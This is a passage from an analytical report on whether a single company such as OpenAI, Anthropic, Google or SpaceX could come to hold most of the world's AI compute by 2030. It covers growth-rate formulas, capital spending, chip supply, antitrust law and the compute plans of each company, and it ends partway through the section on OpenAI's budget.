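The next table shows when OpenAI would pass half for different starting shares and growth ratios. The starting shares are the central estimate for the end of 2025 and the two ends of its 90% range. Each cell gives the year from the fixed-rivals formula, followed in brackets by the year from the fixed-world formula (own calculations).

| Share at the end of 2025 | Growth ratio 1.2 | Growth ratio 1.33 | Growth ratio 1.5 |
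|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2039 (2036) | 2034 (2032) | 2032 (2030) |
| 11% | 2037 (2034) | 2033 (2031) | 2031 (2029) |
| 14% | 2035 (2032) | 2032 (2030) | 2030 (2029) |

Dean's forecast and the tripling and doubling from the podcast both give a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1.2 is close to the recent figure for the largest owners. Epoch AI's ownership shares imply that the annual growth factor of the five hyperscalers' compute was about 1.23 times everyone else's in 2024 and 2025 (own calculation).

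The date depends much more on the growth ratio than on the starting share. At a ratio of 1.33, moving the starting share from 11% to either end of OpenAI's range changes the date by about a year. Lowering the ratio from 1.33 to 1.2 delays it by about four years, because the formulas divide by the logarithm of the ratio, which approaches zero as the two growth rates become equal.

Even a small error in a growth rate can therefore shift the forecast by years. Suppose OpenAI's compute quadruples each year and its rivals' compute triples, give or take 10% (2.7 to 3.3 times a year). OpenAI would then pass half in 5.3 to 10.9 years (own calculation). Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth of quarterly chip sales up to 2025 was wider, at 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. If rivals' compute grew 4.1 times a year, a company that quadrupled its own would lose share and never pass half.

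These ranges also assume that the growth ratio stays constant for years. The ratio will probably fall as the company gets larger, because each further gain requires a larger share of the world's new chips. A date calculated from a small company's recent growth is therefore more likely to be too early than too late.

For a fixed deadline, it is more useful to calculate the growth ratio that a company needs:

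required growth ratio = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/t).

To go from 11% at the end of 2025 to half by December 2030, the deadline in Musk's forecast, a company's annual growth factor would have to be 1.52 times that of its rivals. If its rivals doubled their compute every year, the company would have to triple its own every year for five years. It would then have about 450 million H100e, more than nine times as much as chip makers will have sold worldwide by the end of 2026 (own calculations).

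## What one company would need to get more than half of new capacity

Unless growth in AI compute slows sharply, a company that starts with 11–25% of the world's total would have to get about 52–56% of all new AI chips for four years to hold more than half by the end of 2030. It would have to pay for them, find suppliers willing to sell that much to one customer, and outbid rivals that are also the main providers of rented AI compute. A merger, a government order or a lead in AI that rivals couldn't close might get it past half sooner.

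### Half of the world's AI spending in 2027

Most forecasts of capital spending include things unrelated to AI, so it is better to start from the equipment. The analysts' capex forecasts imply that buyers will spend about $520 billion on AI chips in 2027. Chips make up about $18 billion of the $38 billion that one gigawatt of AI data center costs, so total AI capital spending would be

$520 billion × 38/18 = $1.1 trillion.

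The research firm TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Servers and networks make up $26 billion of the $38 billion, which gives

$920 billion × 38/26 = $1.3 trillion.

Nvidia's outlook fits the higher figure better. The company expects its revenue to grow about 75% in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If data centers still bring in 93% of that revenue, the sites that house Nvidia's equipment would cost about $1 trillion, excluding those with Google's or Amazon's chips (own calculation).

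Half of the world's AI capital spending in 2027 therefore comes to $550–670 billion. We use $600 billion, which pays for about 16 gigawatts.

A developer could rent this capacity instead. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was paying about $9 billion a year for each gigawatt it used and OpenAI about $12.6 billion, so 16 gigawatts would cost $140–200 billion a year (own calculations). Rents have since risen. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 has gone up by more than 60% since the chip's introduction, and that some customers renewing contracts for older Hopper chips agreed to pay twice their original rate. A 60% increase would raise the top of the range to about $320 billion. These figures cover only one year's additions, so a company that took half of the new capacity again in 2028 would pay rent on both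 years' chips.

#### What the developers can afford

Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of $81 billion in October 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year, according to Understanding AI. A rent of $200 billion would be about 2.5 times the October rate. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute. At that ratio, it would need about $410 billion of revenue a year, or five times its October rate, to add $200 billion to its existing compute bill (own calculation). Its revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, but most of that growth came before the third quarter.

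Investors could cover part of the gap for a while. Anthropic raised $95 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 and OpenAI raised $122 billion. Together that is a little over a third of the $600 billion one of them would need to buy the capacity outright. Anthropic also plans to list on the stock market at a value above a trillion dollars, but selling a tenth of the company at that price would raise only about $100 billion.

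#### What the hyperscalers can afford

The hyperscalers are closer. The planned spending in this table comes from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) ("The 730-billion-dollar battle"), an analysis on the German stock market site aktiencheck.de. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Increase needed to reach $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2.7 times |
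| Alphabet (Google) | $200 billion | 3.0 times |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 3.5 times |
| Meta | $140 billion | 4.3 times |
| Oracle (year to May 2027) | $93 billion | 6.5 times |

No hyperscaler could pay for half of the world's AI spending out of its own cash flow. The credit rating agency Moody's calculated that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave together generated $644 billion in cash flow after dividends in the year to June 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). That spending would take 93% of their combined total (own calculation).

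Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt. But if Alphabet borrowed the extra $400 billion, it would add in one year about half of the roughly $770 billion that all five hyperscalers now owe. The five also have $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly not counted in that figure, such as leases on data centers that have not opened yet. Shareholders may object before lenders do. Alphabet lost 12.3% of its market value in one day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

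Google's cheaper chips give it an advantage that the table does not show. If they cost half the average price in 2027, half of the world's new compute would cost Google about $460 billion instead of $600 billion (own calculation). That is still 2.3 times its planned capex for 2026, and Google would have to spend at this level for years. At average prices and under the analysts' flat capex forecasts, a company would need about $2.5 trillion from 2027 to 2030 to reach a majority (own calculation).

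Google may already be preparing to spend on this scale. It has disclosed more than $1 trillion of future commitments for equipment, power and leases, about eight times as much as a year earlier, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Large companies pledge $3 trillion for artificial intelligence"). Meta has disclosed over $800 billion. Some of this money is not for data centers, and payments on some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years, so neither figure shows that a company is about to buy half of the world's chips. A capex forecast of $450 billion or more for a single year would be much stronger evidence.

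### Whether suppliers would sell most of their output to one buyer

Nvidia's chips make up about two thirds of the world's AI compute. A company that could buy only from Nvidia would need about three quarters of Nvidia's output to get half of all new compute (own calculation). Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Nvidia's largest customer, accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. All the hyperscalers together accounted for 56% in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

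Nvidia also discloses how much its largest direct customers buy. From May to July 2025, two of them accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue. A year later, only one accounted for at least 10%, and its share was 16%, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). In the following quarter, the three largest accounted for 14%, 11% and 11%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Many direct customers are server makers that sell to several companies, so these figures don't show who ends up with the chips, but they also don't suggest that one buyer is coming to dominate Nvidia's sales.

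Nvidia has good reasons to keep its sales spread across many customers. A customer that bought most of its output could demand a lower price, which would cut into Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. Favoritism would also drive other customers away. When chips were scarce in February 2024, Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia allocates them fairly. Tweak.dk's *Efterspørgsel på Nvidia-chips overstiger forsyning* ("Demand for Nvidia chips exceeds supply") explains that customers who doubted this might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. In Nvidia's quarterly results in August 2026, Huang welcomed the fact that several leading laboratories were expanding at the same time, whereas a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" (Nvidia, 2026).

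Nvidia has also invested in AI companies that compete with one another, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July 2026 it held $99 billion of equity in other companies. It has also promised to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from smaller cloud companies if they can't find other customers, which makes it easier for them to buy its chips. AMD has financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares, and has since agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

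A very large prepayment might still change Nvidia's mind. Customers paid it $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of its fiscal year, about 9% of its revenue in that period (own calculation), so most buyers get their chips without paying early. But Nvidia has not simply sold to the highest bidder. It is absorbing higher component costs to honor the prices on existing orders, and plans to raise prices only in its next fiscal year.

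#### Nvidia's own purchases as a precedent

Suppliers further up the chain do accept a dominant customer. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, mostly because of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this strategy keeps Nvidia's rivals from getting enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. The strategy also gets Nvidia better prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that in 2027 the memory maker SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00–3.30 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, while AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google would pay $3.70–4.10. At the midpoints of these ranges, Nvidia would pay 19% less (own calculation).

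Nvidia resells what it buys to hundreds of companies, so memory makers and TSMC can depend on it without depending on any one AI developer. To secure as much supply as Nvidia, a developer would have to commit similar sums years in advance. According to Moody's, manufacturers have already sold nearly all of their AI memory for 2027 and 2028. Until 2029, a buyer could therefore get half of the supply only through companies that have already reserved it, mainly Nvidia.

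Those commitments could eventually make Nvidia more willing to depend on one customer. In August 2026, Huang reportedly worried about how much Nvidia had promised to buy while the large cloud companies were trying to rely less on its chips. If they cut their orders, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment, and it might welcome a single developer with enough money. Nvidia has already agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI at a site in Ohio, on condition that the site uses Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. The site's 4.25 gigawatts are about a quarter of what a company would need to get half of the capacity added in 2027 alone, and the first part won't open before 2028.

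In 2025, Broadcom depended on Google for nearly all its custom AI chip sales, and it could not have sold Google's TPUs to others without Google's agreement. Broadcom is now adding customers, and Anthropic alone has about $161 billion of lease obligations for Broadcom-related equipment.

Nvidia's quarterly filings should give an early warning if this condition starts to be met. A single direct customer that accounted for 40% of Nvidia's revenue would be a clear sign if it was itself a cloud company or an AI developer.

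### Why rivals would rent to a competitor

An AI developer could not get half of new compute without the hyperscalers (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle). Companies outside that group buy about 44% of Nvidia's data-center equipment. Counting also the TPUs that Broadcom supplies for Anthropic and the chips that other makers sell, they receive roughly a third of all new AI compute (own rough calculation). A developer that rented that entire third would still need capacity from at least one hyperscaler to reach half.

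Most of these companies already rent to competitors. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft over seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a contract guarantees the owner revenue from chips that might otherwise sit idle if its own AI products failed. Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic, so they profit if it succeeds. Oracle has even less reason to refuse to rent to AI developers, since it does not train leading models. It has $664 billion in contracted future revenue, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

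Anthropic's agreements with its six main partners total at least $518 billion over a decade, or about $52 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of what it would cost to rent half of the new capacity for 2027 (own calculation).

Cloud providers would probably become more reluctant to rent to one company as its share of their chips grew. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop rival models, and that they could curtail its compute, raise the price or end the arrangement. A hyperscaler gives up little by renting out a tenth of its chips, but if it rented half to one company, it might not have enough for its own models and other customers, and it would depend on that company for much of its revenue.

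#### What happens when one buyer bids for half

In the earlier example where OpenAI quadruples its compute each year, it takes 16% of new chips in the first year. Suppose it decides to take 50% instead and chip makers cannot produce more. Everyone else's purchases must then fall from 84% of the supply to 50%, and the price has to rise until they do. If demand falls by e percent when the price rises by 1%, the new price is

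old price × (84/50)^(1/e).

| How strongly other buyers react (e) | Price increase | Yearly rent on half of 2027's additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (strongly) | 30% | $260 billion |
| 1 | 68% | $340 billion |
| 0.5 (weakly) | 182% | $560 billion |

The table starts from a rent of $200 billion and applies the new price to all of the buyer's chips (own calculations). The values of e are illustrative, but recent behavior suggests that e is low. Hyperscalers more than doubled their spending in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while rents were rising. Meta raised its capex forecast partly because it expected components to cost more, so it chose to pay more rather than buy less.

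Higher prices would also help the rivals that already own the most compute. Google and Amazon could charge more for the chips they rent out and use the money to expand. They could also rely more on the chips they design themselves, which would not become more expensive unless TSMC and the memory makers raised prices too. So a bidding war would hurt smaller cloud companies and AI start-ups first, and even all of their compute combined would not give the bidder a majority.

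The buyer's chances are much better if the hyperscalers want to spend less. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capex, was minus $42 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, and its shares fell after it reported this. If investors forced several hyperscalers to cut back, those companies might cancel orders and rent more of their existing chips to whoever still wanted them. But so far, Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

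### Mergers, government orders and other sudden changes

A merger of the five leading AI developers at the end of 2025 would not have created a majority, because together they used about 38% of running compute. Google, Microsoft and Meta, the three largest owners, would have had a majority if they had merged, with about 54% (own calculation).

Competition authorities could stop such a merger. In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Under their 2023 guidelines, US agencies presume harm if the merged company has more than 30% of a market and the deal raises the market's concentration index by more than 100 points. The increase equals twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so if AI compute counted as one market, a merger of Google and Microsoft would raise the index by 2 × 25 × 17 = 850 points (own calculation).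 In the EU, the Merger Regulation lets the European Commission block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition.

Neither US nor EU antitrust law prohibits a company from becoming large by buying chips. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act covers monopolies that companies gain or keep by excluding rivals, and courts usually require a market share well above half. EU law presumes that a company with 50% of a market is dominant, but prohibits only the abuse of that position. The relevant market would probably be something like cloud services or AI models, and a company could have most of the world's chips without having most of either market.

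A rival might complain that the buyer was purchasing chips just to keep them from its competitors. The US Supreme Court decided a similar case in 2007, in which a sawmill had accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of logs. The court ruled that a plaintiff must show that the high bids made the buyer lose money on what it sold, and that the buyer was likely to recover the loss later through its power over the market. A rival might be able to prove the first point against an AI developer with large losses, but the second would be hard to prove while other large buyers remained.

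Merger law probably covers only some long rental contracts. US courts have treated some exclusive licenses as acquisitions of assets, so an exclusive lease of a whole data center might come under merger law, while an ordinary cloud contract probably would not. EU merger law applies if a contract gives the tenant lasting control over a business. In 2024, the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not give Microsoft such control. Authorities could still challenge a rental contract under the general rules against agreements that shut out competitors, especially if it was long and covered a large part of the supply. But they would have to show harm case by case, often after the tenant had moved in. Renting is therefore the route to a majority that authorities are least likely to block in advance.

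#### Pooling by a government

A government could combine companies' compute without a merger. Only the US could reach a majority this way, because it has more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Its government would have to pool about 70% of the compute in the country (own calculation). Chinese owners have about 9% of the world total, so pooling all of it would still leave China far short of a majority.

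In one of the two endings of the scenario AI 2027, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to make the trailing AI companies sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Congress passed that law in 1950 to let the president make companies put defense orders first. Using it to transfer rivals' data centers would go much further, and the companies would very likely sue. The combined compute also might not count as one company's, since the government would presumably want a say in how the leader used it. A request to set aside a fixed share of private compute for a national project would be an early sign of such a transfer.

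#### The collapse of a rival and export rules

If a large company failed, its chips would keep running under new owners or tenants. If OpenAI had collapsed at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had taken over all its compute, Anthropic would have used about 18% of the world total. If Google had acquired Meta's whole fleet, it would have owned about 37% (own calculations). Competition authorities can be more lenient towards the purchase of a failing company, but only if no other buyer would harm competition less.

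A collapse could also make investors more cautious about AI in general. Chips would then become cheaper for the survivors, but the world would also add fewer chips. In the slow scenario, a company starting with an 11% share needs 68% of new chips to reach a majority by 2030.

Tighter rules on exports to China would free up very little supply. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of data-center products to China in the quarter ending October 2026, about 2% of its data-center revenue. A US rule that kept all new chips in the country would redirect up to 30% of the supply. Even then, a company that already took a quarter of new chips would have to get more than five sixths of the redirected ones to pass half (own calculations).

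### Could a lead in AI pay for itself?

The strongest case for an eventual majority is a feedback loop. A company with better AI earns more, so it can buy more compute. It uses the compute to train better models and run more experiments, and its AI does a growing part of the research. Its next model is then further ahead of its rivals' models, so the company earns still more.

Some of this is already happening. Customers that Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2025 were spending about ten times as much with it a year later, and the company is using its revenue to sign huge compute contracts. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an older version of the loop, in which early success attracts investors, customers and talented staff. It argues that this is why OpenAI and Anthropic have led so far, and that AI began to speed up its own development only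 in 2026.

The loop can produce a majority only if a developer with more compute gets a more than proportional share of new compute. If each developer's purchases are proportional to the compute it has, shares stay the same. The leader's share grows if purchases are instead proportional to the square of each developer's compute. OpenAI, which had 28% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, would then get 36% of the new chips that go to the five (own calculation). Even this strong feedback works slowly at first, because several competitors are of similar size.

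The record so far does not show such a strong effect. Google owns more compute than anyone else, but in May 2026 Second Thoughts judged that its models could not keep up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, yet around that time many insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead. Within a few months, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely considered as good as Anthropic's best public model. Second Thoughts expects the two to keep overtaking each other while others struggle to catch up, which would lead to two large buyers instead of one.

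Success can also hurt the leader when compute is scarce. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Its services failed often, and its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding tool, Claude Code, perform worse at least three times. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, and Understanding AI suggests that some customers may have switched to OpenAI. The price of tokens also fell by nearly 60% between May and November, so customers got much of the benefit of better models and chips.

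A company's lead has to last long enough to turn revenue into running chips. A large data center takes about two years to build, while the AI Futures Project put the top American developer's lead at zero to two months. The company can't shorten every step by spending more. Grid connections can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Moody's. SK hynix plans to double its wafer capacity over five years (about 15% a year) and expects that memory shortages could continue well into the next decade (TechRadar's *We have supply for very, very robust growth* (2026)).

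These limits apply to new chips, but a leader could also rent existing ones from other companies. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceX could not make good use of the data center itself. If one developer's AI earned far more per chip than anyone else's, many owners would make more money renting their chips to that developer than competing with it. This could raise the developer's share much faster than construction would, although existing contracts would slow the process and the developer would not own the chips. The developer would need a lead of years rather than months. The clearest sign would be Google or Meta giving up on training its own leading models and renting its chips to the leader.

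## Testing the plans of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

SpaceX plans the fastest expansion of any chip owner, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the most compute, and Google owns the most. They state their plans in gigawatts or dollars, so we convert each plan into H100e to compare it with the world total. The plans are for working capacity, so the totals below count running chips, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter (own calculations).

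| Scenario | Running worldwide, end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39 million H100e | 60 million | 141 million |
| Middle | 39 million | 78 million | 544 million |
| Fast | 39 million | 114 million | 3.6 billion |

### What SpaceX has now

SpaceX reports its capacity as "nameplate compute draw". This is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw, according to Live Trading News' *SpaceX*, which uses the company's quarterly filing. The figure was 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* puts the figure at 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier.

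The chips draw much less than that. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* estimates that only 0.8–0.95 of the 1.4 gigawatts reaches the AI chips, and that cooling, electrical losses, ordinary processors and networking use the rest. This estimate assumes that nameplate power covers the whole facility, but Musk's chip counts suggest that it covers only the IT equipment. On September 25, he said the two Colossus sites had 200,000 Hopper chips, 140,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. At roughly 700, 1,200 and 1,400 watts each, these draw about 0.92 gigawatts. Epoch AI's allowances for servers and networks bring the total to 1.66 gigawatts, very close to what SpaceX reported for the end of that month. The chips therefore use a little over half of the nameplate power, which excludes cooling (own calculation).

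The same chips amount to about 1.67 million H100e, or 5% of what was running worldwide at the time. SpaceX expects 2.5–3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That would be about 2.8 million H100e, or 7% of the world total (own calculations). But as of November 24, the company had not confirmed meeting its October target. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), last updated in August, projected 1.5 gigawatts of IT power at the Colossus 2 site in early 2027. Adding the 0.34 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives for the older site would bring SpaceX to less than 1.9 gigawatts, not counting any new locations.

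### The target for 2027

On SpaceX's August earnings call, Musk said the company would probably have closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 by the end of 2027 (SpaceX, 2026). Later that month he told employees the aim was 10. By October he said he would be surprised by less than 13, which means adding about 10 gigawatts in one year. He has also mentioned 20 gigawatts, but that is a target for power and cooling equipment, and Fortune (2026) reports that he thought 15 was more likely.

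SemiAnalysis believes the plan is realistic. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, base this mainly on how fast SpaceX has built so far. It finished the first 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and it expanded its gas power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, from about 495 megawatts to over 1.2 gigawatts between February and July 2026. Three months later, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and had identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, so construction had not yet started on much of the plan.

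SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts of nameplate capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 would take 2.5 gigawatts a quarter, more than eight times that rate. Power is already a problem at Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that the site has turbines for about 2.5 gigawatts but may keep only about half of them in the long run, and SpaceX has promised to phase out the temporary turbines by July 2027. NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts a slower buildout, with 8 gigawatts by 2028.

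Money is another constraint. At SemiAnalysis's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI in the third quarter of 2026 (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). In *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, Hargreaves Lansdown expects total capex to rise to $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter and thinks the company will need to raise cash within six months. SpaceX is reportedly negotiating $40 billion of loans and bonds for Nvidia hardware, which would buy only about 360,000 Rubin chips, or 1.4 gigawatts (own calculation).

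SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to provide some of the financing and tenants to provide much of the rest. SpaceX can charge $30–50 billion a year per gigawatt because it delivers within months, so a new data center can pay for itself in one to two years. It can charge this much only while compute is scarce. At the roughly $12 billion a year that SemiAnalysis considers a conservative rent, a data center would take about four years to pay for itself (own calculation).

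The plan also depends on Nvidia, because SpaceX has decided to use only Nvidia's Rubin systems for new capacity. Musk said Nvidia would let SpaceX have "a very significant percentage of their GPUs" in 2027. A Rubin chip draws about 2.3 kilowatts, or 4 with its share of servers and networks, so SpaceX would need 2.5 million chips to fill 10 gigawatts. At about $8 million for a rack of 72, the chips would cost around $280 billion. That is up to 40% of the data-center revenue that Nvidia's outlook implies for 2027. Microsoft's share in 2025 was about half that (own calculations).

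Tom's Hardware's performance totals for this fleet are a thousand times too low, but once corrected they imply that one Rubin chip equals about 8.8 H100s. A gigawatt of Rubins then provides 2.2 million H100e, and SpaceX would have about 25 million at the end of 2027. Its share of the world total would be 42% in the slow scenario, 32% in the middle one and 22% in the fast one. The 42% figure is impossible, because in the slow scenario SpaceX would need more chips than the whole world adds that year. In the middle scenario, it would need 56% of the chips added (own calculations). So if SpaceX meets its target, the world total will probably be above the middle scenario, and SpaceX's share will probably be closer to a quarter than a third.

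### Who uses SpaceX's chips

Anthropic leases about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. If those GPUs are all of Colossus 1 plus some Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, they equal about 520,000 H100e, and Anthropic pays $3.30 per H100e-hour. Anthropic expects to pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, when SpaceX should have delivered all the capacity it promised. At prices between $3.30 and the $4.50 Google pays, that would rent 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e (own calculations).

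Google's lease covers another 280,000 H100e, and the start-up Reflection AI rents perhaps 50,000. Tenants would then use about half of SpaceX's compute at the end of 2026. Counting only the compute it uses itself, SpaceX would have about 4% of the world total instead of 7% (own calculations). An unnamed customer also starts paying $1.11 billion a month in December. Unless that customer is Anthropic under another contract, tenants would use well over half of SpaceX's compute.

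Sources disagree about how much capacity SpaceX will rent out after that. SemiAnalysis assumes that SpaceX will rent out half of the capacity it adds in 2027. Live Trading News reports that SpaceX has set aside 60% of its first 10 gigawatts for Musk's own companies, while New Project Media reports in *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* that most future capacity is for outside customers. In November, Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. No contract exists for this, but such a lease would give Anthropic nearly all the capacity SpaceX plans to add in 2027.

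From early 2027, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then take back these chips within months to use for Grok, but it would lose the rent that helps pay for its expansion.

### Musk's two statements

Musk's July 2025 target of 50 million H100e within five years no longer looks far-fetched. If SpaceX reaches 13 gigawatts in 2027 and adds another 10 in 2028, it will pass 50 million H100e around the end of that year (own calculation).

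But 50 million H100e is a majority only if the world total stays below 100 million. To stay below that, the total would have to grow no more than about 1.4 times a year until 2030, starting from 20 million at the end of 2025. It tripled in 2025 and will probably reach 48 million by the end of 2026, after which the limit would be 1.2 times a year. In the middle scenario, chip makers pass 100 million in early 2028.

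For his December forecast to come true, SpaceX would need half of the world's AI compute in 2030, however large that total is. The next table shows what that would take if compute per new gigawatt grows by 34% a year after Rubin (own calculations).

| Scenario | SpaceX's share in 2030 with 50 million H100e | New capacity it needs each year, 2027–2030, for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35% | 5 GW |
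| Middle | 9% | 19 GW |
| Fast | 1% | 130 GW |

In the middle scenario, SpaceX would have to add nearly twice its 2027 target every year for four years to hold more compute than all its rivals combined, assuming that each chip it buys is one fewer for them. If its purchases didn't reduce theirs, it would need to add about 27 gigawatts a year. If it added 10 gigawatts a year, it would have 147 million H100e in 2030, or 27% of the total (own calculations).

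The slow scenario requires only 5 gigawatts a year, but SpaceX would have to take about two thirds of all new compute while almost everyone else stopped buying. SpaceX's AI revenue comes mostly from renting chips to other AI companies, so a crash that stopped them from expanding would probably stop SpaceX too. More plausibly, the hyperscalers' spending levels off after 2027, as analysts forecast, while SpaceX keeps adding 10 gigawatts a year. SpaceX would then have about a third of the world's compute (own calculation).

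### A chip factory and data centers in orbit

One of Musk's two ideas for getting around the limits on Earth is Terafab, a planned chip factory. SemiAnalysis believes his motive is the shortage of chips, which it expects to hold back AI more than a lack of data-center space will over the next few years.

Terafab is unlikely to change the result by 2030. TSMC, the world's most experienced chip manufacturer, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there only at the end of 2024. A company new to the business would probably take longer. Unless it made its own high-bandwidth memory, it would also have to buy it from manufacturers that have nearly sold out through 2028. To match half of the compute that chip makers sell in 2030 in the middle scenario, Terafab would have to make the equivalent of about 17 million Rubin chips. That would take nearly 100,000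 wafers a month, about three quarters of the packaging capacity that TSMC expects to have for all its customers at the end of 2026 (own calculation).

The other idea is to put AI computers in orbit, where solar power is nearly constant and no grid connection is needed. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission conditionally approved up to one million such satellites, according to IBTimes UK's *'Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW'*. Musk describes each satellite as essentially a Rubin rack adapted for space. If each one has 72 Rubin chips, a million of them would provide about 640 million H100e, more than the whole world runs in 2030 in the middle scenario (own calculation). His claim that SpaceX could one day launch more AI than exists on Earth is therefore at least consistent with the project's size.

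The timing is much less favorable. The FCC requires one working satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035 and all of it by 2040. SpaceX hopes to start launching in 2027, but its Falcon rockets now carry only about 2,500 tons to orbit a year. Even at an optimistic 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, a year of launches at that rate could carry fewer than 900 satellites, or 0.55 million H100e (own calculation). To launch many more, SpaceX would need Starship, its new reusable rocket, to fly very often. Morgan Stanley expects very little of SpaceX's 8 gigawatts in 2028 to be in space.

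Orbital data centers need the same Nvidia chips as those on the ground. They could help SpaceX with power and permits, but they would not increase the supply of chips.

### OpenAI

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the $12.6 billion a year per gigawatt that it paid at the end of 2025, it would rent an average of 4 gigawatts over the year. Since it started the year with 1.9 gigawatts, it would end with about 6, or 6.7 million H100e (own calculation). This is at the top of the 5–6 gigawatt range that Epoch AI cites from outside forecasters, and higher rents could lower this estimate.

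OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If this means 12 gigawatts and the new chips are as efficient as Rubins, the company would have about 20 million H100e. Its share of the world total would be 33% in the slow scenario, 26% in the middle one and 18% in the fast one (own calculations). As with SpaceX, the slow scenario has too few new chips to supply both this plan and everyone else's.

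OpenAI has changed its longer-term budget several times. *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (Tangermann) describes a cut from $1.4 trillion in commitments to a plan of about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase in July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month that gave about $856 billion. Stan cautions that the $856 billion includes infrastructure and may not be comparable with the $600 billion.

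If OpenAI's spending rises by the same amount each year, $856 billion works out to about $110 billion in 2027 and $290 billion in 2030. The 2027 amount would roughly cover growth from 6 to 12 gigawatts that year. The 2030 amount would be enough to rent 23 gigawatts, so OpenAI might end 2030 with about 26 gigawatts. That is about 14% of the world total in the middle scenario, a smaller share than in 2027, because the budget grows more slowly than the world's compute in the later years (own calculations).

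This budget depends most on revenue, which OpenAI expects to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI still projects a cash outflow of $278 billion over the period, so it also needs outside funding.

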